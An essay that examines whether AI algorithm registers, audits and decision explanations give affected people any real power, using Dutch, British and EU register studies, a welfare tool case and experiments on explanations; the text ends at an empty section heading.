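# Whether AI transparency tools empower the public or only specialist auditors

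## What are AI transparency tools, and when does one give a person power?

AI transparency tools help outsiders learn how an organisation's AI systems work, where it uses them and how well they perform. They include registers, explanations, audit reports, safety documents and rights of access. Governments and companies publish such material so that others can hold them to account. Who reads it, and what they can do in response, determines whether it gives ordinary people any power over these systems or only equips auditors and other specialists.

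In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman applies for a disability benefit. An AI system scores her application, a caseworker looks at the score, and the agency refuses her. The agency may list the system in an online register and send her an explanation, such as that gaps in her medical record counted against her. An outside firm may have audited the system and published a report, and the law may entitle her to request documents. She could have all of this and still have no benefit and no idea what to do about the refusal.

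### The tools and their readers

An algorithm register is a public list describing the algorithms an organisation uses. Public bodies compile registers for citizens and civil society, and some universities and campaign groups compile their own. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, counted 75 active registers covering government systems, though this count doesn't show how many people read them. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output or how it works in general. The organisation running the system normally supplies it, and an explanation of a particular output is meant for the person affected by that output.

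An audit is a structured test of a system against a stated standard. The system's owner, a hired firm or an outsider can carry it out, and the report may go to a client or a regulator before the public sees any of it. Red-teaming is looser testing in which people probe a system for harmful or faulty behaviour. AI developers often include the findings in a system card, their own report on a model's abilities, risks and test results. Researchers, business customers and governments are best placed to use these cards. The applicant would have reason to read one only if the agency had built its scoring tool on that developer's model.

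A right of access lets a person ask an organisation for information and obliges it to answer. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena distinguish transparency tools that a government supplies on its own initiative from those that respond to a demand from a citizen, a group or a judge. An agency that acts on its own initiative chooses what to reveal. Making a demand gives the applicant the power to choose the question, but she must already know that there is something to ask about, and the answer may not settle much. In Spain, requesters obtained information about a model that the social security administration has used since 2018 to prioritise appointments in managing sick leave. Even after investigators also interviewed people who had access to it, much remained unknown about how the model works and whether it does its job.

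Five audiences might read this material. Affected persons are the people an AI system makes or informs a decision about. The wider public has no case of its own but pays for the agency and votes for the people who run it. Organised intermediaries, such as journalists, unions, ombudsmen and campaign groups, interpret disclosures for others. Professional auditors test systems for a living, and regulators can use legal powers to act on what they read. These readers want different things. A document that serves the applicant well will usually serve an auditor badly, and vice versa. The applicant wants to know whether the agency got her case wrong and how long she has to appeal, while an auditor wants error rates over thousands of cases and has little use for her file.

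The five do not divide cleanly into "the public" and "specialists", meaning people whose training or job lets them interpret technical disclosures. These are two ends of a range, and many of the people who could help the applicant fall somewhere between them. Expertise also differs in kind. A welfare adviser may know benefits law thoroughly but no statistics, while many auditors know statistics but not benefits law. A data journalist is both a specialist and an intermediary. The applicant may happen to be a software engineer, and whatever her job, she is better placed than any auditor to spot a mistake in the agency's record of her illness.

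### Information and accountability

Transparency and accountability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a single person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

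Scholars disagree about whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition. Some would say that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens keeps it, arguing that it separates being held to account from merely volunteering information. The consequences can be fines, a resignation or a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but cannot enforce anything. They depend on a parliament to put pressure on the minister, who then puts pressure on the agency.

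By this definition, disclosure only provides information needed for accountability, because publishing it does not oblige any particular forum to scrutinise it. When an agency fills in a register entry, nobody gains the power to make it answer a follow-up question. The applicant can write to the agency and judge its reply, but she is not a forum because her judgement has no consequences for the agency. An appeal tribunal or a parliamentary committee is a forum if it is willing to take up the matter.

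Bovens deliberately limits the definition to scrutiny after the fact and classes consultation beforehand as participation. A citizen who objects to the agency buying a scoring system at all wants something that this kind of accountability would not provide.

### How disclosure is supposed to change behaviour

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives the fullest account of how information might lead people to act. It compares eighteen disclosure policies outside AI, including nutrition labels, company accounts and reports of toxic pollution. Its model, the "action cycle", begins when a rule compels an organisation to disclose something. Users notice the information, take it into account and change what they do. The organisation notices the change, works out how it affects its own interests, and changes its conduct. The cycle can break at any of these points.

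Transparency fails most easily at the point where people have to use the information. People have limited time and decide mostly by habit and rule of thumb, so information affects them only when it becomes part of a decision they are already making. Fung and colleagues call such information "embedded". An earlier paper by the same group, *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), names three conditions for this: the information must help users get something they want, it must fit the time, place and format in which they decide, and they must be able to understand it. All three can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, according to the paper, most American shoppers did not know what "calorie" or "carbohydrate" meant.

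The paper also distinguishes between having effects and being effective. A policy is effective only when the organisation's response advances the policy's aim. If shoppers read nutrition labels and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease.

The leading example of this is the hygiene grade card in Los Angeles restaurant windows. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and within weeks the county's Board of Supervisors voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades. Inspectors start from 100 points and deduct for each violation. A score of 90 or more earns an A, one in the 80s a B, and one in the 70s a C. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but now diners could see the result from the pavement, for free, while deciding where to eat.

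Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined the county's inspection records, restaurants' revenue from sales-tax data, and hospital admissions across California. They reported that after the cards were introduced, inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent. Revenue also began to respond to hygiene scores, with an A bringing in about 5 per cent more than a B. Scores would also rise if inspectors became more lenient, so Jin and Leslie relied on the hospital data to argue that kitchens were cleaner.

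Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the hospital result and then challenged it. They extended the hospital records from five years to cover 1983–2009 and added the illness reports that California law requires. Southern California had suffered a large salmonella outbreak, apparently traceable mainly to a single egg ranch, and cases were already falling before grading began. In 1998 the salmonella rate dropped by about 20 per cent in Los Angeles and by about 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades.

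Ho and colleagues then ran the original statistical model on the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading policy in those years, and found the same apparent effect. The model also wrongly assumed that foodborne illness and other digestive disorders followed a common trend in the comparison areas, when the first was falling and the second rising. When they corrected this and used Southern California as the comparison, the benefit disappeared.

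Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, maintained that foodborne illness in Los Angeles declined relative to the rest of the state, but accepted that the decline was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighboring areas too, but Ho and colleagues had already tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. The dispute continued in Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. The critics have the stronger case on health, because the raw case counts show the same fall in places without grades.

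Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those stand. Without the hospital figures, though, higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Restaurant Hygiene to Protect Public Health* reports that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58 per cent to 83 per cent by 2003, and mentions some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient. In the terms of the action cycle, the grades had effects but have not been shown to be effective. Advocates of simple disclosure have relied on this example more than any other.

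### Four steps, and the applicant again

For the user, the cycle has four steps: finding the disclosure, understanding it, being able to act on it, and getting a result. The restaurant's window card makes the first two almost effortless, and a diner who dislikes a C can eat elsewhere. Every step is harder for the applicant.

To find anything, she must first learn that an AI system was involved. Since 2016, French law has required individual decisions based on algorithmic processing to include a statement disclosing this. Placement also matters. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena cite an online survey of 469 people in five European countries, in which 70 per cent of those shown a banner announcing an AI system noticed and understood it, compared with 51 per cent of those shown the notice within the page's content. A notice on the refusal letter would be something like the card in the window, while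 a register on a separate government website is closer to the inspection files that diners never looked up.

How well people understand information depends partly on its format, but simplifying it leaves out detail. Fung and colleagues observed in 2004 that a grade replaces complex facts with a simple signal, and the user's judgement with an expert's. The applicant would easily understand a badge reading "audited", but she could not tell from it whether refusing her was a mistake.

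The restaurant comparison fails when it comes to acting on the information, because the applicant cannot take her application to a rival benefits agency. She is more like workers whose employers must label hazardous chemicals. Fung and colleagues found that those labels had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little say over conditions in their current jobs. Where people cannot leave, disclosure has to work through complaint, appeal or politics, and each requires a forum in Bovens's sense.

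She need not take every step herself, since a welfare adviser can find the register entry and a union can pay someone to interpret the audit. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes third parties as critical translators, but warns that their agendas may differ from those of the people they claim to represent. Organised groups also help to sustain disclosure. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter by Fung and colleagues, explains that the burden of disclosure falls on a few organisations with strong reason to lobby against it, while the benefits are spread thinly over many users. This is clearly true of refused applicants, who seldom know one another.

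A result can also come about without any of the steps. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures. This is a disciplining effect, meaning that having to disclose improves conduct whether or not anyone reads the disclosure. If the agency fixed its scoring system before publishing an audit, later applicants would benefit but gain no power, because they could not have demanded the fix and could not prevent its reversal. The manufacturers were probably guarding against a public reaction, so an agency that expects no reaction has less reason to make such a fix.

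Results also differ in how many people they affect. The applicant may win her appeal on the medical evidence without the tribunal looking at the score. The agency can then pay her and keep using the same system to assess everyone else.

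## Who uses public registers of government algorithms?

The little evidence about who reads public registers of government algorithms suggests that few citizens would think of looking, and that specialists who do look learn less than they need. Yet of all the transparency tools, registers seem the best suited to someone like the benefit applicant. She can read them for free without asking permission, and governments often name citizens as their main audience.

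### What an entry contains

Each register entry is a completed form. The Dutch national form has four parts: general information, responsible use, functioning, and metadata about the entry. In *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) note that the form has no separate field for training data, the examples from which a system learns. Officials choose which data to describe in free text, but they must state whether the system is self-learning. The British form, the *Algorithmic transparency template* (2021), has two tiers: a one-sheet summary in plain language for the general public, and eight further sheets for journalists, academics, civil society groups and other public bodies.

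The register forms seldom include questions about what the applicant most needs to know. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorted the forms' questions into 23 topics. Every form had fields for the system's name and the responsible organisation, and most had one for a description. Only the American federal inventory had a question about appeals. Only the Dutch and American forms had questions about risks, and only the French and American forms had questions about outside evaluation.

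Agencies don't always complete the forms, either. The American form was the broadest, covering 21 of the 23 topics, but on average agencies had filled in only 55 per cent of the fields, and they often left the one on appeals blank. Several narrower registers were complete because they required so little information. Even a full entry describes a system rather than an individual decision, so the applicant couldn't learn from it whether the agency had got her medical record wrong.

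### Growth and gaps

Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. The UK followed in November 2021 with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for records that public bodies publish on a central government site. The Netherlands opened its national register in December 2022. Peljto and colleagues report that by 2025 a survey by the researcher Soizic Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana had found 34 registers in the EU, though Germany still has no federal one. Das and Guha cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in government, but only three had a mandatory list of uses and ten more had a voluntary one.

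The Dutch register began with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations. The Dutch interior ministry put the total at 675 in January 2025 and 1,000 that September (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), and Das and Guha counted 1,507 in mid-2026. The British collection is far smaller, passing 70 records in May 2025. It had reached 125 when *Designing transparency for government AI* appeared in April 2026, and Das and Guha counted 133. The Dutch register is larger partly because municipalities contribute to it, while the British mandate covers central departments and some of the public bodies attached to them.

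These totals are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many systems are missing. In January 2026 the British government was asked in Parliament how many AI tools were in live use across central government and how it enforced its standard. Murray (2026), the minister who replied in February in *Government Departments*, gave no number and explained that no single mandated mechanism counts every operational tool. The government enforces the standard through spending controls. To receive money for a tool within the standard's scope, a team must first commit to publishing a record. This requirement is government policy, not law. It gives officials the most leverage over new purchases, and presumably less over tools that a department already has or that arrive in an update to its office software.

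Two months earlier, the government had reported meeting a target. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* records that by December 2025 departments had published entries for every in-scope tool identified as of March that year, and describes the result as a full picture of how central government services use data and algorithms. Murray's answer suggests the result was more modest, since departments had published records for the tools they knew about nine months earlier and the target left out the public bodies attached to departments.

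Das and Guha compared the registers with a separate European catalogue, which gives a rough idea of what may be missing from them. The catalogue listed 135 British AI systems, close to the number of records in the British register, but the researchers could match only six. They matched nine of its 168 Dutch systems. They warn that differences in naming and definition will have hidden some matches, so these figures do not measure omissions. Still, a reader who finds nothing in one list cannot safely conclude that the government has no such system.

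Reporters found more specific gaps in New York's AI inventory. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) notes that the inventory omits the Office of Children and Family Services, although that office had publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train its caseworkers. It also omits chatbots at seven or more county social services departments. In both cases the software came from a private supplier or was used at a lower level of government. Such software can easily fall outside a duty placed on state agencies, even though benefit applicants are likely to deal with government at that lower level.

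### The missing readers

Visitor numbers would be the simplest evidence of use, but neither the Dutch ministry nor the British government gives any in its account of progress. The Government Digital Service lists a March 2026 evaluation of how far the British records increase public understanding and trust. The service describes the method as an analysis of published records, which could show whether the records are clear but not whether anyone has read them. The account mentions "insights" from the evaluation but does not describe them.

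The most detailed study of users is ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), which the Dutch interior ministry commissioned. A researcher held 43 video conversations with 50 people in May and June 2023 and watched them click through the national register. Eight of the conversations were with regulators, eight with specialists or academics, and only four with citizens. The project team had also spent two days in January 2023 talking to people in public libraries.

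Just over half of the 50 respondents were glad that the register existed. But 28 thought it was not yet very useful, 28 thought it was not yet very useful to them as citizens, and 28 struggled with its jargon and abbreviations. Thirty-one thought its aims and audiences were unclear. Many needed the researcher's help to find the page listing all the algorithms. A search for "parkeren" (Dutch for "to park") returned nothing, although "parkeer" worked. According to the study's summary, most respondents found the register clear, easy and reliable, which is difficult to reconcile with the counts in the appendix.

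Those counts probably make the register look better than it is. Most of the people who answered "as citizens" were professionals drawing on their private lives, and they would have coped better with the jargon than most of the public. The study is also three years old. The site was about six months old at the time, and the ministry has since changed its home page. Because the researcher invited people to look at the register, the study doesn't measure how many would have visited it unprompted.

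The oversight authorities and watchdog groups that might use the registers did not find them useful either, according to *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025). The study drew on 33 policy documents and interviews with 27 people, some at these bodies and others at Dutch public organisations that publish entries. Those organisations disclosed selectively. Peljto and colleagues report, from the same research, that only 5 per cent of entries included a fundamental-rights assessment and that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. The registers' failure to help overseers and watchdogs is more serious than the public's lack of interest, because these groups are paid to read them and cannot pass much on to anyone else if the registers do not help.

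For *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), the research company BritainThinks recruited 36 members of the public from across the UK, 32 of whom finished the study. In April and May 2021, they discussed examples from parking, recruitment and policing. At the start they knew almost nothing about public bodies' use of algorithms, though a few remembered the system that graded school exams in 2020. Even after weeks of discussion, they thought they would be unlikely to use published information about the algorithms unless they had a problem themselves. They still wanted all of it published, and expected journalists and researchers to examine it on their behalf and raise concerns.

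People can reasonably want registers to be public even if they don't read them, just as most would object to secret trials although few read court judgments. But this means the public was relying on professionals to read the registers, and the Dutch watchdogs found too little information in them to do that job.

The British panel divided the information into two levels, as the official template later did, but wanted the first level to go directly to the people affected. Participants suggested signs, letters and local announcements explaining that an algorithm was in use, what it was for, and how to ask a question. In the government's template, the first level is a summary sheet inside the published record, so people see it only if they find the record. Eight of the Dutch respondents similarly asked for decision letters to mention the algorithm involved.

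The panel was small and not representative, and it met before AI chatbots became common. People today have surely heard of AI, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), a British parliamentary report, still found that they are often unaware when it is being used in ways that affect them. The applicant could have known that governments use AI without knowing that an AI system had scored her own claim.

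The Global Partnership on AI, an international body, has also studied the subject through case studies of Chile, the EU and the UK. Juan David Gutiérrez, who helped to count the world's registers, led the project in 2024. *Designing transparency for government AI* describes the project's main questions as why governments adopt transparency schemes and how transparency can avert controversy and improve trust. Like much of the interest in registers, these questions concern the publishers more than the readers.

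### One welfare tool in detail

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a study at Delft University of Technology, examines in depth a single entry in the register of an unnamed Dutch city. The entry describes Avola, a tool that encodes welfare law as software rules and advises caseworkers on whether someone is eligible for benefits, though the caseworker makes the decision. The city classes Avola as high-risk, and it is about as close as any real system to the one in the applicant's case.

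The study had only eight participants: four municipal officials, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office, and one each from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation, which both campaign on such issues. No welfare applicants took part. After interviews and a first workshop, six of the eight attended three-hour sessions in which they marked up a map of the system and its oversight. The researchers had drafted the map largely from the register entry, so most of the gaps participants noticed were gaps in the entry.

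The entry was quite detailed for a register. It listed the datasets Avola uses and the articles of law it applies, described the caseworker's discretion, and explained how to complain or request information. It also recorded that the city had carried out a data protection assessment and a fundamental-rights assessment, but the only information it published about each was the word "Yes".

The campaigners could not tell from the entry who had done the assessments, whom the assessors had consulted, or whether the results still applied to the version of the software in use. The entry also did not make clear what kind of algorithm Avola was, what its incident reports contained, or whether anyone acted on them. One participant observed that the entry stressed the caseworker's final say but could not convey the conditions in which caseworkers decide. That is a serious omission because human judgement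 is the main safeguard offered, and a caseworker who is short of time and must justify every departure from the software's advice may not exercise much of it.

The ombudsman's staff cared more about what happened to the citizen than about how the system worked, and they contributed the least to the maps. They asked whether citizens could tell which of their data the tool used, and they could not see which department handled information requests. One said the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power". These differences complicate the popular proposal to write registers for intermediaries instead of citizens, because the campaigners would have welcomed technical detail that would have done little for the ombudsman's office. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, which de Troya and colleagues cite, concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform.

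City officials then let the researchers read the unpublished fundamental-rights assessment. It contained no evidence of rights violations. In response to a question about the measures used to evaluate Avola's errors, the city wrote that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city did not track error rates. The assessment also mentioned "legal tests" before the software went into use but did not describe them. An official's account suggests that the city lacked the expertise or resources to complete the assessment properly, and the contractor that built Avola may have had better records.

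The register entry gave no error rate because the city had none. A citizen who noticed the gap and filed an information request would have received a document without the number. Publishing more of the city's paperwork would not have helped, because the city had not counted the errors, and nobody can know that errors are marginal without counting them.

De Troya and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how a mistake could survive in these conditions. An out-of-date official record leads Avola to give the wrong advice, and the caseworker accepts it, assuming that software which merely applies the law must be right. The citizen's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. If the city handles each complaint separately, nobody notices that several people have had the same problem, and nobody asks the contractor to fix it. The ombudsman asks how the city tested the software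 and learns only that there were tests. A campaign group considering a lawsuit finds no error figures to use as evidence.

A study of eight people and one tool cannot show how common this is, and a city that opens its files to researchers may be more careful than most. But the most important finding does not depend on how many people took part, because the researchers read the assessment themselves.

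### Harmless systems and the disciplining effect

Some critics object that registers leave out the systems that matter. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, whose work Peljto and colleagues summarise, found that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontentious municipal uses and excluded welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Organisations have an obvious motive to leave such systems out. Seven people in the Dutch user study wondered why anyone would register a sensitive algorithm when doing so would likely bring questions and trouble. Reporters have often had to expose the most controversial welfare systems.

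The criticism is weaker than it was in 2020, because the city in the Delft study registered a high-risk welfare tool and labelled it high-risk. Agencies are now also selective about what they disclose within entries. The Dutch consumer and competition regulator, ACM, told NL Digital Government, a Dutch government website, that it describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms to avoid undermining its own supervision. That is a fair reason where companies could use the detail to evade the rules, but outsiders cannot check how often it applies.

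Defenders of registers say that compiling them disciplines organisations, and Nieuwenhuizen found signs of this. According to Peljto and colleagues' account of the research, civil servants filling in the form must consider whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is, and how they are managing the risks. Another team's six case studies at Dutch public organisations reached similar conclusions. An official describing Amsterdam's practice told NL Digital Government that registration is only a starting point and that the real work is discussing safeguards, risks and responsibilities. Respondents in the user study also thought that registration made organisations more aware of their algorithms. Nieuwenhuizen calls the registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public organisations, but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency.

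Registers probably do prompt some reflection inside organisations, because an organisation that must list its algorithms has to find out which ones it has. But the evidence consists mainly of people describing their own organisations, and Nieuwenhuizen calls the effect only "potential". These accounts also do not establish that reflection led anyone to correct or withdraw a system. Avola is a discouraging example. The city registered the tool and completed an assessment that asked directly about error measures. Officials answered that errors were too rare to count, and because no reader was in a position to reject that answer, they could carry on using the tool.

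### The Dutch turn to auditors

The Dutch government has looked to professional auditors as readers of its algorithm register. Members of parliament had complained that the register was filling up too slowly and asked whether registration should become a legal duty. In a letter of September 2025, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations replied that it should not for the time being. The letter describes greater transparency towards citizens as the register's main purpose, but adds that the register increasingly serves public authorities, supervisors and scientists. It gives no usage figures for any of these groups.

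The ministry proposed developing its Algorithm Framework, the government's guidance on responsible use, into standards that an auditor can test, instead of creating a legal duty. An independent IT auditor would judge how far an organisation meets the standards and write a statement. The organisation's leaders would answer for that statement to its elected representatives, such as the city council, and national regulators would base their supervision on this. The ministry also asked the central government's own audit service to check the quality and completeness of register entries. Ministries had already promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

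This plan adds a forum in Bovens's sense, which the register lacks. A council can summon the alderman responsible for a tool like Avola and demand its error rate. An auditor who found the answer given in Avola's assessment should object to it. An audit of the register could also help ordinary readers if it forced organisations to fill in blank fields.

However, citizens would have a smaller role under the audit plan. The register was originally designed to let them scrutinise the government themselves, but under the plan they would depend on councillors, who would depend on auditors. The auditors' standards would come from the government, which wanted the IT auditing profession to help write them. The letter does not give affected people a part in choosing what to test. Councillors may also find an audit statement no easier to read than the applicant would find a register entry, and they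 have limited time to read it.

### The EU's database

Unlike either national scheme, European law makes registration compulsory. Article 71 of the EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, which Peljto and colleagues still described as a future database in 2026. It should eventually let people look up certain systems from across the Union in one place, including some that national governments have never listed.

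Article 49(4) of the EU AI Act puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a non-public section of the EU database. There are arguments for secrecy in policing, since a suspect might exploit a detailed description. But the exemption covers whole fields of government, including some that Cath and Jansen criticised the first city registers for leaving out. It also most affects people who have few other means of influence. An asylum seeker generally has no public entry to read and cannot vote, while a refused benefit applicant can vote against the council that bought the software.

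The Act's definition of AI may exclude other systems. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, expert systems, which reason from rules, count as AI, but linear and logistic regression do not. No exhaustive list is possible, according to the guidelines. Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana worry that simple rule-based tools for scoring people or deciding eligibility could escape registration. The Dutch city lists Avola, a rule-based eligibility tool, as high-risk, but whether anyone would have to enter it in the European database depends on how regulators interpret the definition.

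## Do explanations help non-specialists understand and challenge AI decisions?

An explanation of an individual decision has two advantages over a register entry: the organisation sends it straight to the affected person, and it concerns her own case. Experiments suggest that explanations can help people predict what a simple system will do and often make them feel better informed. Explanations do much less to help people notice when a system is wrong. Researchers have rarely tested whether explanations help people overturn decisions.

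### One loan refusal explained in two ways

Suppose a woman applies for a £10,000 loan, and the lender's software scores her application using four facts. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 60 points. The average applicant scores 70, but she scores 54, so the lender refuses her.

Feature attribution explains a score by showing how much each input moved it. It is easy to apply here because this invented model only adds and subtracts. Each applicant starts with 50 points and gains one for every £1,000 of income and one for every year at her current address. She loses 1.5 points for every £1,000 she already owes and two for every percentage point of her district's default rate, the share of past loans there that borrowers failed to repay. The effects below come from comparing the borrower with the average applicant.

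| Input | Average applicant | The borrower | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | £32,000 | £30,000 | −2 |
| Existing debt | £6,000 | £10,000 | −6 |
| Years at address | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Default rate in her district | 4% | 9% | −10 |

The effects add up to −16, which is the difference between 70 and 54.

Many real models combine their inputs in more complicated ways, so software has to estimate the effects. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes the two best-known tools for this. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model, and finds a simple additive formula that gives nearly the same results. If f is the model and g is the simple formula, LIME minimises the sum of [f(x′) − g(x′)]² × π(x′) over all the copies x′, plus a penalty for making g complicated. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies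 that closely resemble the applicant. SHAP does something similar but takes its weights from game theory, using a rule for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players to divide credit for the prediction among the inputs.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. The borrower fell six points short, so the lender could tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had owed £4,000 less. It could also truthfully tell her that she needed £6,000 more income, six more years at her address, or a home in a district with a default rate of 6 per cent. The lender or its software supplier determines which of these counts as "smallest" by choosing how to compare pounds with years and districts. Designers often look for the mathematically closest alternative. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*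 (2025), which included a two-day study of 41 people in realistic credit scenarios, warns that applicants may have different ideas about which change takes the least effort.

The borrower can see from the attribution that her district lowered her score more than anything else. In an average district she would have scored 64 and got the loan, so she might well complain that the lender is judging her by her neighbours. The counterfactual about debt gives her something practical to do, but she could do it without ever learning that the lender considers her district.

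Neither explanation would help her judge whether a lender should use district default rates at all, whether 60 is a sensible pass mark, or how many reliable borrowers the model turns away. The attribution also depends on the comparison the lender chooses. If the lender compared her with the average applicant from her own district, the table would show zero effect from the district, even though the model and the refusal would be the same.

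Counterfactual advice can also go out of date. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who assumes that her explanation will still hold when she is two years older. She would be right under the invented model, which ignores age. But a more complicated model might treat debt differently by age, and she could spend two years paying off £4,000 and be refused again.

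### Understanding and trust

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known early experiments on understanding. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. In the first, with 1,250 people, the model used either two inputs or eight, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any differences had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

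Participants who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, and in this limited sense they understood it. Those who saw the eight-input formula guessed worse than the other groups, apparently because there was too much to take in. If a lender sent a borrower forty weights instead of four, she might be less able to predict its decisions.

Few researchers test understanding directly. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* that most evaluations of explanations either ask people how satisfied they are and how well they think they understand, or use models that are already accurate and leave little to correct. People's ratings of their own understanding are an unreliable measure. In a study for *Information That Matters* (2024), only four of 24 people said they did not understand an algorithmic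 decision system well, even though they had not yet received any explanation of it.

People rate their understanding and trust higher when they receive explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts explaining a model's predictions, with and without an explanation written by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The written explanations had moderate effects, raising perceived understanding by 0.47 standard deviations and perceived trust by 0.39. The standard deviation here measures how much the changes varied from person to person. People whose sense of understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust, although the study could not establish that one caused the other.

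The format of an explanation matters too. In a loan-decision study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people given counterfactual explanations reported understanding them less well than people given feature-based ones. This is a little surprising, since a counterfactual such as "you needed £4,000 less debt" sounds simpler than a table of effects. However, the participants were judging other people's applications, and a counterfactual may be more useful to someone planning their next application.

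Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found only a weak correlation, about 0.20, between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This is usually read to mean that differences in explainability account for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. The result matters more to a company trying to win customers than to a person affected by a decision, because a borrower whose application the lender has misjudged gains nothing from trusting the lender more.

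An explanation can also satisfy people without convincing them that a decision was fair. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), about 200 people rated counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision. Their overall satisfaction depended mainly on whether the change seemed feasible and whether they trusted the explanation, while their fairness ratings did little to predict it. Satisfaction surveys would therefore be a bad way for a lender or its regulator to find out whether explanations expose unfair treatment.

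### Spotting a wrong decision

Before their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors did not predict whether seeing the formula would help people correct the model's mistakes. People who understood the model better might be better able to correct it, but they might also follow it more readily. To test this, the researchers ended the experiment with two unusual apartments, one of which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's estimate for that apartment was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, and this was visible to anyone who could see the formula.

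In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants who saw a model's formula corrected its price estimate for an unusual apartment less than those who saw only the prediction. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and more ordinary prices, gave the same result. In the third, participants who made their own estimates before seeing the model's were better at correcting it. In the fourth, the researchers added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. It seems the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. The last two findings suggest that an explanation helps more when something prompts the reader to compare it with the facts of the case.

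*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the most thorough summary of later work. This meta-analysis pooled 27 articles that measured how accurately people sorted cases into categories, such as good and bad credit risks. People who received AI advice with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help. They scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations, based on 7,706 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who received explanations with the advice would outscore one who received advice without them about 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if explanations made no difference.

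Even that figure may be too high, because the studies with the greatest risk of bias reported the largest benefits. When Haag excluded them, the estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Feature attribution had a small positive effect (0.11) and counterfactuals had practically none (−0.02), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Results vary somewhat around the average. A parole experiment with non-experts, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), reports that people made fairer decisions when the AI's advice came with information about its fairness. Ordinary attribution does not provide that information. A good explanation may therefore need to address the particular fault that someone is looking for.

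These findings are hard to apply to the borrower because participants in most of the experiments made the decision, as a loan officer would. Unlike them, the borrower knows what she earns and owes, so she could spot a false record that no participant would have reason to doubt. But the participants had instructions, practice rounds and often payment for accuracy, while she has only a letter. The experiments are good evidence that adding explanations does not make a loan officer a reliable check on the software, but weaker evidence about what affected people could do with explanations of their own cases.

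### Expert readers

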